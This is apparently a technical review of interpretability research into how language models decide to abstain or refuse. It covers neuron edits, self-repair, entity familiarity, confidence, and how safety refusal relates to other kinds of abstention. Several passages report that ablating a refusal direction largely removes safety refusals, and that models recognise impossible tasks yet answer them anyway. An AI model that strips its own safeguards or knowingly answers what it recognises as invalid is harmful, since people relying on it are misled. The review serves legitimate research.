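Two attribution methods are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, and integrated gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along a path of inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits based on LRP, IG or a combination of the two raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. The table compares LRP's rows with the average of three random sets that had as many rows in each layer as LRP's set.

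| Harmful prompts | Rows zeroed | Refused, LRP rows | Refused, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The random control shows that choosing the right layers is not enough. However, comparing against it exaggerates the improvement on hate prompts, because the unmodified model already refused 48.8% of them and the random edits lowered this rate. Editing the selected rows raised the refusal rate 54 points above the control's but only 33 above the original model's. The medical and legal results are harder to interpret, because zeroing a tenth of the rows reduced the model's score on school-level maths to zero.

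Eswar and colleagues call an edit specific if editing matched random rows does not reproduce its effect. The edits look less specific if the term also requires that little else changes. For hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, but the search accepted only settings that kept this figure to 10% or less, when any existed. On a harder test of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Maths accuracy fell by 22 to 34 points.

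LRP and IG both produced refusal, but they mostly chose different rows. The Jaccard similarity of their top 1% was between 3% and 6% for every model and type of harm, so the two sets shared about 6% to 11% of their rows. Random selection would give a similarity of about 0.5%.

Eswar and colleagues therefore describe each edit as "one realization" of a sufficient set, and do not claim that its rows are necessary or unique. If two methods produce the same behaviour through largely separate rows, success alone cannot identify one set as the mechanism. However, the sets overlap slightly, and the shared rows might produce much of the behaviour. Removing those rows from both sets and repeating the edits would test this.

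Zeroing either set makes the model refuse, so complying depends on both sets, as in the both-needed rule. Many different interventions can cause refusal by disrupting compliance. The result doesn't show that the model contains several spare copies of a refusal mechanism, as the word "redundant" might suggest.

### Are neuron groups unique and transferable?

Half of Yavuz's study is the capital-city experiment described earlier, in which 12 neurons mattered but showed no sign of carrying information about particular capitals. The other half uses two-step riddles and was prompted by a demonstration from Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba.

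One of Yavuz's riddles asks who killed the father of the film's main character. To answer it, the model has to identify the main character as Simba and then his father's killer as Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asks only for the intermediate answer, in this case who the main character is. A riddle counts as flipped if the model then ranks the intermediate answer, Simba, above the right one, Scar. Across its two halves, the study used four interventions: zeroing, mean ablation, resampling from other questions, and this kind of patching.

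A set of twelve neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset. In the last two rows of the table, an effect of 1 means that patching removed the model's whole preference for the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles flipped by the selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Riddles flipped by random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
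| Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* riddle | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped riddles with two separate sufficient subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the neurons' own riddle | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect on other riddles | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In 17 of the 28 flipped riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so in the other 11 riddles a separate sufficient subset might still exist elsewhere in the model.

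Several different sets of neurons can each be enough to change an answer even without backup circuits. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and additive effects can look like an either-or rule when the model is close to changing its answer. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the preference for the right answer by 0.5 logits. If that preference starts at 1.8 logits, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 neurons contain three non-overlapping sets that can each flip it. If it starts at 3.8, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four.

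Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Separate sufficient subsets existed for 13 of 15 riddles with a preference below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 above that level. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the finding is tentative. If the same holds for abstention, many different sets of neurons should be able to switch a model that only slightly prefers "I am not sure", but few should switch one that strongly prefers it.

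When Yavuz rephrased a riddle, the ranking of the subsets by effect stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The same neurons had little effect on other riddles. They also did not purely carry the intermediate answer, because replacing their activations with those from an unrelated riddle still removed most of the preference for the right answer.

The capital-city neurons transferred much more widely, but apparently because they supplied a nearly constant signal. This complicates the search for abstention neurons, because a unit that controls how readily the model answers in general should affect many kinds of question, but so should a unit whose constant output the model depends on. Resampling can help distinguish the two if the model's readiness to answer varies between the questions in the sample.

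### Self-repair

Ablating a component sometimes does less damage than its contribution would suggest, because later components respond to the change, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, and they named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the model's most likely token.

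Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by separating a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to a token's logit, from the total change after ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

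When individual attention heads were ablated on ordinary text in several families of models, later layers often compensated for the loss. This self-repair was incomplete, and its extent varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. For some tokens, the model's prediction improved after the ablation.

Part of the effect came from the final normalization. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual vector shorter, so the normalization scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. Another part came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, and cancel less when one of those components is removed.

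A cancelling neuron and a true backup can produce the same measurement. Suppose an early component adds 2.0 to the logit of "I am not sure", and compare these two possibilities:

| | Early component | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling, before ablation | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Cancelling, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, before ablation | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

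With either a backup or a cancelling component, ablating the early component lowers the total by 0.6 and self-repair is 1.4, but the conclusions about necessity differ. A backup preserves 70% of the signal, so ablation makes the early component look less important than it normally is. With a cancelling component, none of the signal remains after ablation. The early component's net effect was 0.6, which its direct effect of 2.0 overstated.

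The best-known apparent backups are in GPT-2 Small, in the task described earlier, where the model completes a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' increased contribution helped preserve the behaviour. Removing the name movers and backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

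Their search scored a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model.

### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair comes from connections that are already active before any ablation. In the true-or-false experiment described earlier, they lowered the dose of the one or two core neurons behind each model's verdicts from 1 (the normal value) to −1 (the value from a prompt with the opposite answer). The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

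$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Units with a negative slope are counterweights, which contribute more as the core's signal weakens, and units with a positive slope are relays, which pass the core's signal on.

One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 logits in the unmodified model. When the core took its value from the matching false statement, the same neuron raised the margin by 0.47 logits, restoring about 17% of the margin that the swap had removed. An experimenter who looked only at the altered model might conclude that the neuron was a backup that became active after the swap, although it had already been influencing the verdict.

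Varying the strength of the intervention can distinguish these explanations. A backup that switches on when the core neurons fail should stay flat at low strengths and then rise, whereas a counterweight should change steadily.

The evidence for steady change is fairly good. Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The high share of counterweights may reflect the selection, since Ahmad and colleagues studied only units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words connected with truth or falsity. Units whose input weights matched the core's output vector more closely also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models, so the slopes are less likely to be just a product of the intervention.

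A quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses better than the straight line did, but the curvature was small. A smooth response is enough for the main argument, even if it isn't exactly linear.

Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the increase in three units that Ahmad and colleagues examined closely. This is consistent with the estimate of around 30%, because swapping a value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector the way deleting one usually does.

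They then tested the name task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the line. All seven were counterweights, and five were among the documented backups. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the name that the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13.

The two accounts are closer than the word "counterweight" suggests. A counterweight is defined only by its slope, so a unit that contributes 0.7 normally and 1.3 after the core's signal disappears also counts as one, although it never opposed the answer. The backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment look much like this. Together they already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as more name movers disappeared.

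The counterweight and backup accounts still differ over units that have no influence until something else fails. Gong and colleagues prove that examining units one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a unit from an irrelevant one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule such units out. The counterweight account therefore probably explains some self-repair, but it has not replaced the backup account.

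They also conjecture that counterweights might explain why refusal partly recovers after researchers remove a refusal direction, but they did not test this. It is also unclear whether counterweights explain why, in the role experiment, about half of the role's effect on abstention survived when Huang and colleagues zeroed their coordinates. Varying the coordinates in small steps and recording what later components add to the logit of "I am not sure" would help show whether those components compensated for the ablation.

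### "The abstention neurons"

The phrase "the abstention neurons" implies there is only one such set, which current experiments rarely establish. In the role experiment, vectors built by t-test or from all the coordinates also reduced abstention, and most of the H-Neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had close correlates that the probe left out. The rows in Eswar and colleagues' study varied with the type of harm as well as the attribution method. In Qwen3 8B, LRP's rows for hate and crime had a Jaccard similarity of 0.45, but neither set had a similarity above 0.13 with the rows for medical or legal prompts.

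A selection method can consistently pick the same units and still miss the ones that produce the intended effect. Eswar and colleagues also ranked rows by average activation, and on ordinary text this ranking hardly changed when they used 8 samples instead of 128. Yet when they used it to choose rows for the refusal edit, refusal of hate prompts fell from 48.8% to 12.4%.

A set of neurons can still be useful if it isn't unique. Eswar and colleagues argue that rows chosen for editing a model need only be sufficient and specific, while rows claimed to be the mechanism must also be necessary. Yavuz similarly calls neuron groups "useful handles on model behaviour". To make a model abstain more, a developer needs only one set that works with tolerable side effects, but stopping needless abstention may require finding every set that can trigger it.

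Redundant units can also be useful for monitoring. In the example, unit 1 is on for 90 of the 100 abstentions. A monitor that reads only unit 1 would detect 90% of the abstentions, even though ablating that unit would prevent only 20%.

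## Familiarity and confidence as causes of abstention

After finding units that change how often a model abstains, an experimenter still has to work out what information those units normally carry. There are two leading accounts of abstention on factual questions. In the first, a chat model declines by default, and recognizing the person or thing in the question switches the default off. In the second, the model abstains when its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. The two accounts usually predict the same behavior, because models tend to be confident about famous people and unsure about obscure ones. Their predictions can differ when the name is familiar but the answer isn't, as in a question about which street a famous singer lived on at the age of six.

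### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for a recognition signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They had the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as one naming the director of *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

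They then passed the residual stream at the last token of each name through sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Let $f_{j,t}$ be the share of entities of type $t$ on which feature $j$ is active. The feature's score as a detector of unknown entities is

$$s_j = \min_t \left(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\right).$$

Suppose a feature is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones, a difference of 60 points, and on 50% of unknown songs and 15% of known ones, a difference of 35. If the differences for films and cities are both larger than 35, the feature scores 35, the smallest of the four. Taking the minimum favours features that separate unknown from known entities of every type. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting known entities.

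In the smaller model, the best features appeared in the middle layers, starting around layer 9. The top unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the top known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected.

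To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat models 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question, and counted stock replies such as "I don't have access to real-time information". In the smaller model:

- Adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention to almost 100% for all four types. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born.
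- Adding the known-entity direction lowered abstention slightly. In one example, it led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown.
- Projecting the unknown-entity direction out of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream lowered abstention considerably.

The larger model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing recognition signal.

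The third result is the strongest evidence that the signal matters in ordinary use. The steering results are harder to interpret because the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so it outweighed everything the model had computed at that position. Ferrando and colleagues compared the added vector with ten random features at the same strength and layer, which helps rule out the possibility that its size alone caused the effect.

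They also found a way that recognizing an entity could affect the answer itself. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts about the entity from there to the end of the prompt. These later heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The unknown-entity signal may therefore make the model less able to retrieve an answer, as well as more likely to abstain. They did not measure how much of the change in abstention came from the change in attention.

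### A default to decline

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, seems to decline to answer by default and to override that default when it recognizes a name. Interpretability researchers asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologized and said it could find no record of such a person. By tracing the model's features, they found that a group of "can't answer" features had promoted the first word of the apology. These features received direct input from features that are active in conversations with an assistant in general. Features for unfamiliar names also contributed, and a generic first-name feature helped activate them, so the model appears to treat a name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

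When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, because features for known entities and known answers inhibited them. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features' activations:

| Question about | Intervention | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
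| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |

The first two results fit the account. The third was unexpected and differs from the result in Gemma, where the unknown-entity direction was enough to make the model decline to answer. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, which suggests that the traced features are only part of the mechanism.

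The account explains one kind of hallucination, in which the model recognizes a name but cannot recall the fact requested. Suppose the default contributes 2 units towards declining, and recognition subtracts 3 units for a famous athlete, 2.5 for a well-known researcher and nothing for a stranger. The model then declines only the question about the stranger. If someone asks for a paper by the researcher and the model cannot recall one, recognition has already overridden the default, and nothing in this account prevents the model from making one up.

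Claude 3.5 Haiku made an error of this kind when a user asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough activated the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline. This is a single case, but the intervention is evidence that those features helped cause the error.

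Weak recognition also doesn't prove that a model lacks the answer, since it can know a fact about an obscure entity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system which answers only when an entity is familiar will abstain more on rarely mentioned ones, so some users will get fewer answers than others. It also reports that steering induced and suppressed abstention equally easily, whereas in Gemma 2 the effect was stronger in one direction.

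### Comparing confidence with a threshold

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most direct test of the confidence account. They used multiple-choice versions, with four options each, of difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The first of four phases measured the models' confidence without an option to abstain, and the second added that option. In the third, the experimenters steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence, and in the fourth, the prompt stated how confident the models had to be to answer.

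In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Kumaran and colleagues then tried to predict its abstentions from its earlier confidence, the question's difficulty, features of the wording, and how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. Confidence had roughly ten times the standardized effect of any other predictor, but it still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (pseudo-$R^2$ = 0.106, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

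A question's match with Wikipedia can serve as a crude measure of familiarity, since well-documented subjects tend to have more relevant text. In the second phase, the match had no significant additional effect once the statistical model included confidence. In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained less on questions with better matches, even at the same confidence and stated threshold, but this effect was about a fifth as large as that of confidence. The search found nothing for 32% of the questions, which received a score of zero, so the measure is too poor to rule out a larger role for familiarity.

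Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. The added vector was at most 6% as long as the residual stream vector, so activations stayed much closer to normal than in the experiment on known entities.

Across the same range, conditional accuracy fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma answered about 20 questions per 100 correctly at the low-confidence end and about 50 at the high-confidence end. Between the two ends, it answered 59.5 more questions per 100 and got about 30 more right, so its accuracy on the additional answers was roughly 51%. That is almost as good as the 59.2% it achieved while abstaining on two-thirds of the questions. Steering controlled how often Gemma answered, but the abstentions it produced were only loosely related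 to whether Gemma would have been right.

### What the mediation analysis measures

Steering could have altered the model's confidence or the rule that turns confidence into a decision. To separate these, Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They used two mediators:

- **Confidence redistribution** ($M_1$) is the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining.
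- **Policy shift** ($M_2$) is the change in the predicted chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence in the best answer.

Let $X$ be the steering strength, from −2 (low confidence) to 2 (high confidence). Leaving out intercepts and error terms, the equations are

$$M_1 = a_1X, \qquad M_2 = a_2X, \qquad \operatorname{logit} P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1M_1 + b_2M_2,$$

where the logit of a probability is its log-odds. The total effect, $c$, comes from a separate regression of abstention on steering alone. The share that passes through confidence redistribution is

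$$\frac{a_1b_1}{c} = \frac{-0.55}{-0.82} = 67.1\%.$$

The reported figure is therefore arithmetically correct. Multiplying the coefficients 0.11 and −5.15 gives −0.57 instead of −0.55 only because they are rounded. The total effect also matches the raw abstention rates. As the rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, the log-odds of abstaining fell by 3.27, which is 0.82 for each of the four units of steering strength.

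The percentage is harder to interpret than to check, because the three routes add up to more than the total:

| Route | Effect per unit of steering | Share of the total effect, −0.82 | Share of the three routes' sum, −1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence redistribution | −0.55 | 67.1% | 50% |
| Policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% | 20% |
| Direct effect, $c'$ | −0.32 | 39.0% | 29% |

In a linear regression, the three would sum to $c$. In a logistic regression, adding strong predictors tends to enlarge the other coefficients, so the numerator and denominator of the 67.1% are on somewhat different scales. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the effects do not sum to $c$ but consider their relative sizes interpretable. The ratio between the first two routes, about 2.5 to 1, comes from a single regression and avoids this problem. Their statement that the two routes together account for 93.3% of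 the effect is misleading because it seems to leave only 6.7% for the direct effect.

The causal reading also assumes, as Kumaran and colleagues state, that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, and that the change in confidence comes before the decision. The first assumption is mostly met because the experimenters set the steering strength themselves. But a mediation analysis must also assume that no third factor affects both confidence and abstention, and controlling the steering does not guarantee this. Kumaran and colleagues compared each question with its own unsteered version and controlled for difficulty, which raised the share to 71.0%. These checks account for stable differences between questions, but they do not rule out some other effect of the vector that changes both confidence and abstention.

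The assumption about order is the most doubtful. Gemma picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "abstain" had a higher probability than every real answer. $M_1$ measures the change in that margin, so it is close to a restatement of the decision and can't separate a change in confidence from a push towards the abstention option.

Suppose the best answer has a probability of 37%, abstaining has 25%, and the other three answers share the remaining 38%. A vector that only doubles the odds of abstaining raises its probability to 40% and lowers the best answer's to 29.6%. The model now abstains, and $M_1$ is −22.4 points, although the four answers have kept the same probabilities relative to one another. The analysis would count this as confidence redistribution even though the evidence for the answers had not changed.

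A better mediator would be the best answer's share of the four real answers' total probability, which stays the same in this example. Kumaran and colleagues already compute such a measure to compare the first two phases. They could also apply the vector in the first phase, where there is no abstention option, and see whether it raises confidence. The steering experiment shows that the vector can control abstention, but without such a test, the 67.1% is weak evidence that it does so by changing the model's confidence in its answers.

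### Verbal confidence and the decision to commit

To explain abstention by confidence, we also have to specify which kind of confidence matters. Kumaran and colleagues found that, in all four models, the confidence a model expressed in words predicted abstention even after they controlled for its answer probabilities. This was surprising because verbal confidence was worse than answer probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

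Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with a different task. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate prompt, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or abstain. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

$$\text{decision–truth gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

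The gap is a measure's AUROC for predicting abstention minus its AUROC for predicting correctness. In four models that did not use step-by-step reasoning, verbal ratings had gaps of 0.05 to 0.26 across two sets of questions. For confidence based on answer probabilities, most gaps were close to zero or negative. In four reasoning models, verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

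A positive gap could arise even if verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 60%, that confidence predicts abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore subtracted the part of verbal confidence that answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence includes a separate readiness to commit to an answer.

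The subtraction does not fully settle this. Suppose the evidence for the answers to two questions is equally strong, at 0.6, but the model misjudges it as 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second. If both the rating and the later decision depend on the misjudged value, and the threshold is 0.6, the model abstains on the first question and answers the second. Subtracting the true evidence from the ratings leaves −0.1 and +0.1, which predict the decision perfectly but do not predict correctness. Kumaran argues that if the rating were a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither the decision nor correctness, but this holds only if the error does not influence the decision. The data show that the rating and the decision share something beyond the evidence in the answer probabilities, which could be a readiness to commit or a consistent mistake about how likely the answer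 is to be right.

Whatever familiarity and confidence share seems to exist before the model is told that it can abstain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the residual stream just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Before the answer options appeared, the AUROC for abstention was 0.68, so much of the signal developed while the model was choosing an answer.

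Kumaran also found that the activations formed two clusters along the decision direction, as if the model had already made an all-or-nothing choice. The clusters are weaker evidence of such a choice if Kumaran used the same 2,000 questions to train the probe and to look for clusters, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate its training examples into two groups even when the underlying signal is gradual.

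To test causation, Kumaran built one steering vector from questions with high and low verbal confidence and another from questions with high and low answer-probability confidence. The two vectors overlapped, so he removed from each the component along the other, leaving one vector specific to verbal confidence and one specific to answer probabilities. In the layers he steered, the cosine similarity between the original vectors was 0.35 to 0.48, so this removed only 12% to 23% of each vector's squared length.

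Steering towards low confidence along the verbal part raised Gemma 4's abstention rate. Steering towards high confidence lowered it less, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the part specific to answer probabilities also changed abstention. Two separate directions can therefore influence the decision, which would be unexpected if the model had only one confidence signal. Steering along a random direction of the same length would show how much of the change is specific to these two directions. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 and the parts left after subtraction would have been harder to interpret.

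### Knowing that a question has no answer

Both accounts assume that some internal signal about the question or the answer influences what the model does. An informal experiment posted on a research forum found a signal that seemed to have little effect on whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained. The experiment used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions, about 1,030 of which have no knowable answer, for example because they are subjective or about the future. A probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

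On average, the probe also rated the unanswerable questions that the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than those on which it abstained. If the model based its decision on this signal, the opposite should be true. The result resembles the claim in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems and attempt them anyway.

Llama abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), slightly more often than on unanswerable ones. This could be sensible, because a question counts as answerable if an answer exists, even if an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know it. Many of the answerable questions come from trivia tests, and both the familiarity account and the confidence account would predict abstention on obscure trivia. If abstaining is a default that recognition switches off, the model might still answer an unanswerable question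 such as whether humans will ever live on another planet, because the question contains no unfamiliar name.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe can find information that does not govern abstention, but it is not good evidence that abstention is unrelated to what the model knows. The probe's accuracy may also exaggerate how well the model represents answerability. The answerable questions came from existing tests and the unanswerable ones from SelfAware's makers, so the probe could rely on differences in style or topic. A 3-billion-parameter model judged the replies, and people checked only 15 of them. Steering the model along the answerability direction would be the most direct test of whether that direction can affect abstention, but the experiment did not include it.

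### Telling the accounts apart

Taken separately, the accounts make different predictions about the same question:

| Question | Familiarity account | Confidence account |
|---|---|---|
| Famous person, fact the model can't recall | Answers, and may invent something | Abstains |
| Obscure person, answer easy to infer from the question | Abstains | Answers |
| Same question, with an instruction to be more cautious | No change | Abstains more often |

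The Karpathy example fits the first row of the familiarity account, but it does not refute the confidence account, because the model may have been wrongly confident in a plausible title. The response to stated thresholds in the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study fits the confidence account, and recognition alone does not explain it. No experiment has compared all these cases in one model.

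The existing data also do not cleanly separate familiarity from confidence. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity known if the model could answer questions about it, so their features may reflect how likely the model is to answer correctly as well as whether it recognizes the name. They found a separate feature in the chat version of Gemma that was active on text about unknown or undisclosed information. This feature predicted the model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which suggests that models have signals of uncertainty beyond name recognition.

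The two accounts could describe stages of one process. A model can recognize a name as soon as it has processed it, but it can have confidence in an answer only once it has a candidate. Kumaran and colleagues' results fit this order, because their probes found almost no information about confidence at the end of the question, before Gemma 3 had processed the options. In the sigmoid model used earlier, the default to decline would be part of the threshold $b$. Recognition could lower $b$, as the inhibition of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests, or raise the evidence $e$ by helping the language model retrieve facts, as the attention results in Gemma 2 suggest.

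An experiment could measure how familiarity and confidence each affect abstention in a single model. Researchers would sort questions into four groups by whether the model is familiar with the entity and whether its confidence in the answer is high or low, measuring confidence without an option to abstain. If abstention depended only on confidence, the model would abstain equally often on familiar and unfamiliar entities at the same confidence. If it depended only on familiarity, questions about equally familiar entities would have the same abstention rate whether confidence was high or low.

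The researchers would then add the known-entity direction at a moderate strength, once normally and once while holding the activations that carry answer confidence at their unsteered values. Suppose abstention on unfamiliar entities falls from 60% to 20% in the first case and from 60% to 50% in the second. About 30 of the 40 points would depend on the change in confidence, which would support a process in stages. The other 10 would point to a more direct route from recognition to the decision. If the rate fell to 20% in both cases, recognition would be switching off the default without changing the model's confidence in its answer.

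## Whether one mechanism serves every reason for abstaining

Familiarity and confidence both concern what a model knows, but models also abstain because a question is ambiguous, because it has no answer, or because a request is harmful. If one mechanism produced all of these replies, a developer who made a model say "I don't know" less often might also weaken its safety refusals. Researchers usually look for such a mechanism by computing a direction for each reason and comparing the directions. The results so far range from almost no overlap to a great deal.

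Even "missing knowledge" may cover more than one cause. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's answer is right from whether the question can be answered. In models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary answer confidence indicated whether the answer was right but not whether the question was answerable, so a model can be confident in its answer to a question that has no answer. A probe on the models' activations recovered much of the missing information about answerability. On questions with naturally occurring false assumptions, classifiers trained on the models' outputs scored 0.50 to 0.54, close to chance.

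### Safety, knowledge and impossible tasks

The idea of a single direction comes from safety research. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in activation space largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Their finding left open whether the same direction matters when a model abstains for other reasons.

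Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, computed one direction for safety refusal and another for abstention due to missing knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusal from 98% to 16%, but abstention due to missing knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. In this model, abstaining for lack of knowledge does not require the safety direction.

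The opposite test is less informative. Removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe separated the two sets of knowledge prompts perfectly. The experiment therefore shows independence only one way, because it leaves open whether safety refusal would survive an intervention that stopped knowledge-based abstention.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied tasks that break a formal rule, such as computing the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They tested 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on maths and code. A single direction separated possible from impossible tasks with an average AUROC of 0.939 before the models had written anything, yet the models often answered the impossible tasks anyway. The direction's average cosine similarity with the safety direction was only 0.087. Du and Hu conclude that the models recognize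 impossible tasks but do not route that signal to the mechanism behind safety refusal.

The signal can still influence replies. Steering Mistral 7B along the impossibility direction changed how often its replies acknowledged that a task was invalid, by 33 to 44 percentage points more than steering along a random direction. The effect worked both ways and in both subjects.

A low cosine between the impossibility and safety directions is limited evidence for separate mechanisms, because harmful requests and impossible sums differ in subject matter as well as in the reason for abstaining. Du and Hu therefore built a third direction from the model's replies to impossible tasks, contrasting tasks where it noticed the problem with tasks it answered anyway. This direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction but only 0.08 with the safety direction. That is better evidence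 for separate mechanisms, though the comparison is still between a direction defined by replies and one defined by prompts.

Du and Hu also compared six instruction-tuned models with base models and found low cosines in both. Tuning changed the cosine by between −0.008 and +0.110. They infer that the separation largely predates safety training. But base models have had little training in refusing, so their harmful-minus-harmless direction probably reflects what the prompts are about. If tuning barely changes the angle, the angle in the tuned models may mostly reflect subject matter too.

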